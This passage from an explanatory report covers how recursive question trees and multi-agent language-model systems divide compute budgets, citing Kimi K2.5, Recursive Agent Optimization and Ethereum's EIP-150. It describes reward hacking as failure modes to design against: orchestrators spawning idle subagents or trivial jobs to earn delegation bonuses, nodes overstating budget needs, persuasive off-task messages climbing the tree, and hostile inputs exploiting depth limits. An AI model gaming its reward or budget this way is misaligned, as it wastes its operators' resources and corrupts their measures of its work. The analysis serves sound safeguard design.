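What the model learns depends on c, the amount subtracted from its reward for each unit of budget it uses. Suppose that a one-unit guess is right half the time and a 100-unit tree is right 90 per cent of the time. At c = 0.002, the average reward is 0.70 for the tree and 0.498 for the guess. At c = 0.005, it is 0.40 for the tree and 0.495 for the guess, so the model would learn not to ask subquestions. If c is zero, the reward does not discourage waste.

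De Sabbata and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to reason only when it helps, using a reward based on the value of computation. The models used 20 to 37 per cent fewer tokens and stayed about as accurate. They learned how long a single model should think, but not how to divide a budget among subcalls.

Charges can also apply to delegation. *History Matters* (2026) trains models to decide whether to answer a question or hand it on. The reward subtracts the cost of the model that answers, plus 5 per cent of that cost for each handoff. Each dollar counts as 100 points, so a correct answer that cost a tenth of a cent and took two handoffs would earn 0.89 points instead of 1. *BAMAS* (2025) describes training a model to choose one of four ways for a group of agents to collaborate, based on the task and the user's budget. The reward includes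 a heavy penalty for exceeding the budget and a small bonus for staying under it.

A model trained with only one charge or one budget may learn a single habit suited to that setting. To adapt, it has to see its budget and practise with many budgets. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that work over several turns.

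Working out which choices in a tree deserve the reward is also hard. Suppose H gives 60 units to one subquestion and 10 to each of four others, and the final answer is right. The 60 units may have been essential, or H may have succeeded despite wasting 50 of them. Rewarding the whole tree with a single score makes every choice in it more likely, good or bad. The software could test one grant by changing it and running the tree again, but testing every grant in a tree with 1,000 subcalls would take 1,000 extra runs, and random variation would make the results less reliable.

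*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists eight levels at which training can assign credit, from the whole team down to a single token. It finds that few studies assign credit for messages between agents or for the decision to create an agent. Budget division depends on that decision. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), another survey, counts 56 core methods of assigning credit, some of which use a language model to judge intermediate steps.

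### Training models to delegate

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, tried to solve the credit problem by scoring every node. One model plays every node in the tree and decides when to create a subagent, what to ask it, and whether to run several at once. Each node earns a reward for its own task and can earn a bonus for its subagents' success:

```
reward = own success + λ · (share of immediate subagents that succeeded)
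```

If λ is 0.4 and a node completes its task with help from three subagents, two of which succeed, the node earns 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. The bonus depends on the share of subagents that succeed because a bonus based on the number of successes would reward using unnecessary subagents. In most of the experiments, λ was zero because the model already delegated often enough to learn from its own attempts.

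The training software compares each node's reward with the average reward of the top node in other attempts at the same problem. It also gives every level of the tree equal weight. Otherwise, in a tree with one top node, 10 subagents and 100 subagents below them, the model would learn almost entirely from the lowest level.

Both measures helped. Gandhi and colleagues trained four versions for 100 steps on TextCraft-Synth, an artificial game in which an agent has to make an item from parts it may have to make first. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version completed.

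| What each subagent's reward depends on | Levels weighted equally | No weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Its own task | 89 | 75 |
| The top node's task | 79 | 61 |

The game can check automatically whether a subagent made its item. For the other tests, Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge whether subagents succeeded. A model trained on such a judge's errors would learn the wrong lessons about delegation, and those errors are most likely on questions that people can't easily check either.

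The main experiments compare the trained recursive agent with an agent that trained on the same tasks but could not delegate. OOLONG-Real contains questions about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and DeepDive contains questions that require a chain of web searches. The step counts cover only tasks on which both agents at least partly succeeded. Each pair gives the agent without delegation first.

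| Test | Score out of 100 | Average steps | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, all tasks | 73 and 96 | 54 and 115 | 35.7 and 19.8 |
| TextCraft-Synth, hard tasks | 20 and 88 | 252 and 694 | 180.0 and 73.3 |
| OOLONG-Real | 20.3 and 32.0 | 7.1 and 61.5 | 12.6 and 175.4 |
| DeepDive | 24 and 40 | 5.2 and 121.2 | 13.3 and 233.0 |

The training taught the model to use subagents. Wang found that untrained models gained nothing from a second level of recursion, but this agent went as deep as ten levels on hard TextCraft-Synth tasks, although training had capped the depth at six. It also adjusted its recursion to the task. It usually split long transcripts once and went no deeper, and on DeepDive it went deeper on questions that only it could answer than on questions that both agents could answer. It launched 83.9 per cent of its subagents in parallel on TextCraft-Synth, but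 only 1.6 per cent on DeepDive, where each search depends on the one before.

These results don't establish that the model learned to divide a budget well. Each agent had a maximum number of steps and recursion had a maximum depth, but there was no shared budget, and the reward did not penalize compute use. On DeepDive, the recursive agent took 23 times as many steps as the single agent. A fairer test would give the single agent the same number of steps, perhaps as repeated attempts followed by a vote. DeepDive also had only 50 test questions, so the improvement from 24 to 40 per cent represents eight more correct answers. Gandhi and colleagues call for evaluations that measure how efficiently such agents use compute.

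### Learned division at equal cost

None of these experiments shows a trained model dividing a budget better than a fixed rule that uses the same total compute. The most direct evidence on this question comes from *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which uses the number puzzle Countdown. The model has to reach a target using each given number once. For example, it can make 10 from 1, 4, 6 and 8 with (8 − 6) × (4 + 1).

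The model can start several child threads, each exploring part of the search. A child receives only what its parent passes on and returns only a successful solution, if it finds one. *ThreadWeaver* (2025), a later system of the same kind, also prevents threads from accessing one another's work before they return their results. These threads are therefore much like the nodes of a question tree.

Pan and colleagues trained a model with 228 million parameters from scratch in two stages. They first trained it to imitate 500,000 searches by a hand-written program, which already divided the work among threads. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct solutions without penalizing token use.

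After the imitation stage, with about 20,000 tokens for each puzzle, the model that divided its search among child threads solved 80.1 per cent. A model that searched in a single thread, ran seven times and took the most common solution solved 66.6 per cent. With fewer than 4,000 tokens, the model with child threads did worse, because coordinating them used up some of the tokens. These results are good evidence that how a system divides a fixed budget matters, but the division came from the hand-written program, and the researchers set the number of threads.

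Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy from 75.5 to 83.4 per cent when the model chose its own number of threads. It also raised the average number of child threads from 6.1 to 8.2 and the total number of tokens by 52.5 per cent. To test whether the gain came from better choices or from using more tokens, Pan and colleagues told the model to use ten threads both before and after this stage. Accuracy was 83.2 per cent before and 83.3 per cent after. They conclude that the model had mainly learned to use more tokens, not to make better decisions within a fixed budget. Always starting ten threads would have been about as accurate. When left to choose, the trained model used fewer but longer threads, so it probably saved few tokens, if any.

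Countdown may be an unfavourable test for learned division. The reward did not favour using fewer tokens, and a puzzle with four numbers may have few branches worth much more effort than the rest. A task that mixed easy and hard subquestions would leave more to learn, though perhaps not much more. In the example with 100 units, perfect knowledge of both curves raised the average from 1.71 with an even split to 1.78, a gain of 4 per cent. Taking back unused units raised it to 1.85, even with the subquestions in random order.

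## How depth limits and budgets can be gamed

A model that learns to divide a budget can also learn to exploit the way the budget is granted or scored. In the ideal question tree, no node has a reason to do so, because every node is a copy of the same H and wants the top question answered well. A copy that asked for 50 units more than it needed would take them from copies with the same aim. A department head in a company, by contrast, may ask for more money than she needs because she benefits from running a bigger department.

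This argument applies to exact copies of a well-meaning person, but the nodes in practical systems may be different. Training may reward a node for its own answer without counting the work that answer creates for the rest of the tree. Even a well-meaning node can give a faulty answer that creates more work for other nodes. People outside the tree can also write inputs that exploit its limits.

### Nodes that ask for too much

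A node often has more information about its question than its parent does, so it may be useful for the parent to ask how many budget units the node needs. *Screening budgets* (Wagner, Miller and Zeckhauser, 2006) describes a similar arrangement in companies, where a central office allocates money to divisions that know their own productivity better than the office does. Each division cares about its own output and ignores what the money could do elsewhere, so it always prefers a larger budget.

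The model has two types of unit, High and Low, and two kinds of spending, personnel and materials. Both types use personnel equally well, but High makes better use of materials. If a unit spends p on personnel and m on materials:

```
output = K · p^a · m^b
```

An earlier draft, *Screening Budgets* (Wagner, Miller and Zeckhauser, 2004), works through an example in which K is about 8.7 and a is 0.2. The value of b is 0.4 for High units and 0.1 for Low units, and 30 per cent of units are High. An office that knew each unit's type would give each High unit 24, which would produce 40, and each Low unit 3, which would produce 10. But if the office doesn't know the types and offers a choice between these two budgets, every unit will take 24. Each Low unit then produces 17.4, less than it spends, and the office's average gain per unit falls from 9.7 to about 0.2.

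The office can do better by requiring a unit that wants a larger total budget to spend most of it on materials, which are worth less to Low. The table compares this screening menu with simpler rules. The last column uses a scale on which the fixed budget is zero and full knowledge is 100 per cent.

| Rule | High's budget | Low's budget | Office's average gain | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
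| Office knows each unit's type | 24.0 | 3.0 | 9.70 | 100% |
| Screening menu | 8.95 | 5.20 | 8.34 | 36.8% |
| Equal totals, divided by the unit | 5.49 | 5.49 | 7.85 | 14.0% |
| Equal totals, divided by the office | 5.24 | 5.24 | 7.55 | 0% |

Under the screening menu, High gets 7.26 for materials and 1.69 for personnel, while Low gets 1.73 and 3.47. Low would produce about 11.8 with either budget, so it gains nothing by pretending to be High. To achieve this, the office has to give High far less than 24 and impose a lopsided split between materials and personnel. Even the best menu therefore recovers little more than a third of what the office loses by not knowing whether it is funding High or Low.

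Wagner and colleagues also examined spending records from a large electricity and infrastructure company. Units that overspent on materials instead of personnel received more money that year and larger budgets the next, as the model predicts. The pattern is consistent with screening but doesn't prove that the company used spending to identify its productive units.

The incentive to ask for too much could easily arise in a question tree. If nodes shared a budget under a reward like the one Gandhi and colleagues used, which covers a node's own task and ignores compute, a node would gain by overstating its needs. An honest H may also ignore better uses for her share of the budget, but only because she can't see the other branches, and she would give a truthful estimate if asked. Wagner and colleagues note that the office may approach or even reach the full-knowledge result if the units' preferences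 about other uses of the money are similar enough to its own.

The screening menu is harder to transfer to question trees. A parent could let a node choose between 60 units, mostly reserved for web searches, and 30 units to spend on anything. This would sort the nodes correctly only if those that could make the best use of a large grant also gained the most from searching. There is no obvious reason to expect this in question trees generally.

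A tree of subcalls also allows remedies that the company model leaves out. An inflated request does little harm if subcalls run one at a time, stop when they have an answer, and return any unused budget. A developer can also rerun a node with a smaller grant and check whether its answer gets worse, whereas the model assumes that the office never learns how productive a unit was, or learns too late to act.

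### Whether a shared goal makes prices unnecessary

Even honest copies of H may have trouble working out where a unit of budget would do the most good. In an online discussion of HCH, one participant argued that economists' explanations of inefficiency in firms and markets all assume people with different interests, so most of the inefficiency should disappear if everyone has the same ones. A critic of HCH replied that prices also carry information about what things cost and how useful they are. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who seemed to share a goal but still had plenty of coordination problems.

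Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They had trusted one another to be honest all along, but the charge greatly reduced the negotiating because each person could see from it what a risk cost the others.

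The defender of the shared-goal argument accepted that prices can help honest people. He said conflicting interests cause a further loss, because each side tries to distort the price. He also suggested gathering information might not be a big problem in HCH, where labour is in theory free and unlimited.

The case for internal prices is stronger in a tree with a budget, because work there uses up a limited supply. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard subquestion, the threshold of 0.45 percentage points for each extra unit is already such a price. If every node knew that threshold, each could decide when to stop without seeing the other branches. Honest nodes would follow it without any deduction from their reward. But if training rewards a node only for its own answer, the reward has to subtract the price of the units used, or the node will learn to ignore the threshold.

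The top node still has to set the minimum gain that justifies another unit of budget. If it guesses 0.2 points when the right value is 0.45, every branch will ask for more than its share and the budget will run out early. The nodes would also still have to estimate how much their next unit will add.

### An answer that demands attention

A node can take up other nodes' time through what it writes, without asking for any units. The critic of HCH imagined a node far down the tree that ignores its question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the person at the node above is convinced, she passes the argument up, and the next person may do the same.

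No one in this example needs to intend harm. In a tree with ten levels and ten subcalls per node, the lowest level has a billion nodes. If one in a million of them writes such a message, there will be 1,000 messages, each with eight nodes between its author and the top. If each of those nodes passes on half the messages it receives, about four will reach the top. If the messages are persuasive enough for each node to pass on 90 per cent, about 430 will. The messages that reach the top will therefore be mainly the most persuasive ones, whether or not they are true.

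Each added level multiplies the number of messages by ten, so the number that get through grows with depth whenever each node passes on more than one in ten. Unlike the universal answer, these messages can spread in a tree that always halts.

A budget limits how much work a message's author can do, but passing the message up may use no more budget than passing up an ordinary reply. Ought's suggestion that a parent could increase a child's budget later might make the problem worse, because a parent could respond to an urgent message by giving its author more units.

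The example is a thought experiment, and nobody knows how often real nodes would pass on such messages. The critic expected that copies of himself would watch for them, though he was not confident. He said he would be more optimistic if the copies could run experiments to check one another's claims. Another participant agreed that the spread of persuasive messages could become a major problem, but saw no strong evidence from real organizations that it makes teams useless.

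### Rewards for delegation in Kimi K2.5

A model that learns from rewards may learn to collect a reward for delegating without getting any useful help. Moonshot AI had to deal with this problem when it trained a model to direct subagents, as described in its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial example of its kind.

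One copy of the model, the orchestrator, receives the task. It can do the work itself, or create subagents with their own instructions and run several at once. Each subagent returns a single message. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator and uses fixed earlier versions of the model as subagents. It chose this design so that the orchestrator could learn to work with subagents as they are, without the software having to divide credit between them.

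Moonshot names two failures. In "serial collapse", the orchestrator does everything itself even though it could delegate. In "spurious parallelism", it creates many subagents without dividing the task in a meaningful way. The reward has a term against each:

```
reward =   λ₁ · (bonus for creating subagents)
         + λ₂ · (share of subtasks that subagents finish)
         + (score for the final result)
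```

An invented example shows why Moonshot might need both. Suppose that early in training the orchestrator solves 60 per cent of tasks alone but only 50 per cent when it delegates, because it is still bad at dividing them. It could also start a few idle subagents and do all the work itself, which would keep its success rate at 60 per cent. The table gives the average reward for each approach, assuming the idle subagents never finish anything.

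| What the reward includes | Works alone | Delegates real parts | Works alone with idle subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Result, plus 0.2 for creating subagents | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Result, plus both bonuses of 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Without a bonus, the orchestrator would stop delegating before it had practised enough to do it well. A bonus only for creating subagents would teach it to create idle ones. Adding the bonus for finished subtasks makes real delegation the best choice, but the orchestrator could still earn 1.00 by giving its idle subagents trivial jobs that always finish. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training these tricks earn nothing and only the final result counts.

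Moonshot also limits the orchestrator's "critical steps". At each stage of a run, the software counts the orchestrator's own steps, usually one, and the steps of the slowest subagent working at that stage:

```
critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + slowest subagent's steps)
```

If three subagents take 20, 10 and 10 steps, the stage counts as 21 critical steps, although the system takes 41 steps in total. Splitting the 20-step job in half reduces the count to 11, while splitting one of the shorter jobs doesn't lower the count. The training tasks include broad searches and long documents that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. The prompts don't tell the orchestrator to delegate, but it can finish more of these tasks if it delegates.

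The survey's interpretation of critical steps as a penalty on false parallelism seems only partly right. Critical steps measure waiting time, so they can limit delay without limiting total work. The orchestrator could add 97 useless subagents to the stage above, and the critical-step count would stay at 21 as long as none of them took more than 20 steps.

The trained system outperformed a single K2.5 agent on all three tests that Moonshot reports: BrowseComp, WideSearch (which asks for long lists of facts), and Moonshot's own test.

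| Test | Single agent | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the system also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. Moonshot AI's product announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, claims that running time fell by 80 per cent in internal tests and gives limits of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls.

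Much of the gain on BrowseComp comes from having more room for text. A single agent failed a task if its text grew beyond the model's limit. When the software cleared old text instead, the single agent scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the system with subagents. The orchestrator was limited to 15 steps on this test, but each subagent could take up to 100, so the system may have done far more work in total. Moonshot designed its own test to use tasks that suit being split among subagents. None of these comparisons includes an orchestrator trained without the two bonuses, so they don't show how much the bonuses helped.

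Independent results suggest that K2.5 may still use more subagents than it needs. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators. K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash ran a moderate number and saved the most time. How a model arranges the work seems to matter more than how many subagents it runs.

Other models have the opposite problem. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), an agent trying to speed up a GPU program could create a partner but never did. The researchers' system then assigned two agents to separate parts of the job. One reached a dead end, but the other made 12 changes that raised the program's score from 0.34 to 0.49. This is a single case, and the improvement may have come from the narrower assignments as much as from the second agent.

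### How callers exploited Ethereum's depth limit

People outside a system can also exploit its limits, for example by writing inputs that make a language model do far more work than a task needs. Attackers have targeted both the depth limit and the compute budget of Ethereum, a network of computers that run shared programs called contracts. Every operation on Ethereum uses gas, a unit of computation that the user pays for. A contract can call another contract and pass it some gas, much as a node grants part of its budget to a subcall.

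Ethereum also caps nested calls at 1,024. As RareSkills' *EIP-150 and the 63/64 Rule for Gas* explains, an attacker could make a chain of calls down to level 1,023 before calling the target contract. The target would then be so close to the limit that its own calls would fail. If the target marks a debt as paid and calls another contract to send the money without checking whether that call succeeded, a failed call will leave its records showing a payment that never happened.

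The attack was cheap. Each call cost 40 gas, so 1,023 calls cost about 41,000 gas plus some overhead.

A question tree with a depth counter has a similar weakness. If a hostile document leads H to pass a question down a long chain, the node that has to judge whether a plan is safe may have a counter of zero and be forced to guess.

Buterin (2016), in *EIP-150*, proposed a solution that makes the depth limit almost irrelevant. A contract with g units of gas left, after paying for the call, can pass on at most:

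```
g - floor(g / 64)
```

If the contract tries to pass on more, the software reduces the amount to this maximum. The proposal also raised the price of a call from 40 gas to 700. The Ethereum Foundation (2016) announced in October that the network would adopt the proposal in response to a series of attacks.

To see how this limits depth, let G be the gas at the start and gₙ the gas available after n nested calls. Each contract pays 700 for the next call and passes on 63/64 of the rest:

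```
g_(n+1)          = (63/64) · (g_n - 700)
g_(n+1) + 44,100 = (63/64) · (g_n + 44,100)
g_n              = (63/64)^n · (G + 44,100) - 44,100
```

The second line adds 44,100 (63 × 700) to both sides. The chain must stop when gₙ falls below 700. Buterin recommended a limit of 5.5 million gas per block (a batch of transactions). A single chain that used all of it could make 306 nested calls. Buterin's estimate is about 340, presumably because he made slightly different assumptions.

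If contracts could still pass on all their gas, 5.5 million gas would be enough for more than 7,800 nested calls at the new rate, and attackers could reach the old limit. With the 63/64 rule, 1,023 nested calls would take more than 400 billion gas. Doubling the starting gas adds only about 44 levels, because the available gas shrinks by a fixed fraction at every level.

### Safeguards and what they miss

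The simplest safeguard is to keep the meter outside the nodes' control, so that a node can't hide what it has used. But the meter counts pointless subcalls the same way as useful ones. It can also miss some usage, such as extra subagents that don't count toward a limit on critical steps.

Charging for units gives a node a reason not to waste them, provided the charge affects the reward of the node that decides to spend them. It works badly if the prices are wrong. In 2016, attackers flooded Ethereum with operations that used little gas but required slow reads from disk. EIP-150 raised the price of one of these, looking up the size of a contract's code, from 20 gas to 700. Even that may have been too little. *Gas cost increases for state access opcodes* reports that the malicious transactions took about 20 to 80 seconds each when researchers replayed them, compared with a few milliseconds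 for an average transaction, and proposes raising the prices again, roughly threefold. A question tree that charges one unit per call has the same problem if some calls read 200,000 tokens and others read 100.

Charges and strict limits can also teach a model to do too little. Moonshot found that models trained under rigid token budgets kept cutting their reasoning short even when they later had more tokens available. Its solution, Toggle, alternates between training with and without a budget, and applies the budget only to problems the model already solves often enough. On an earlier model, Toggle reduced output by 25 to 30 per cent with little effect on performance. Moonshot calculates each problem's budget once, at the start, from the lengths of correct answers, so a model can't increase its budget by padding later answers.

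Audits can detect waste that a meter can't. A developer could pick branches at random, rerun them with smaller grants and see whether the answers change. The extra calls add up quickly because branches overlap. In a full binary tree with 1,023 nodes, rerunning the whole branch from each node in a random one per cent sample takes about 92 calls on average, or 9 per cent of the number in the original run. A sample of that size would have a 1 per cent chance of catching a single padded grant, and a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one if there were 100.

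The audit sample has to include nodes that spent little. Wagner and colleagues point out that traditional budget inspections check only for overspending, so they miss unproductive units that should have received less. Audits can also fail if the auditor is another copy of H, because a message that persuaded the original node may persuade her too.

A cap on each child's share limits the damage from a runaway subcall and leaves the parent some budget in reserve. It also limits depth, and a cap of one half would rule out the earlier chain of 1,023 nodes. But the reserve can help an attacker. Suppose a contract on Ethereum has 640,000 gas left after the charge for making a call. It can pass on at most 630,000, which leaves 10,000 for itself. If the call needs 650,000, it will fail, but the parent may still have enough gas to finish and record the job as done. An attacker who controls the starting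 gas can arrange this, so the parent still has to check whether the call succeeded.

A cap on each call also doesn't limit what one child receives in total. A parent that called the same child five times, each time with half of its remaining units, would give away 97 per cent of its budget if the child used everything. The software can prevent this by applying the cap to each child's total. However, a strict cap also blocks some good divisions. If H has 100 units and each of two subquestions needs 60, a cap of one half prevents her from answering either, when she could otherwise have answered one.
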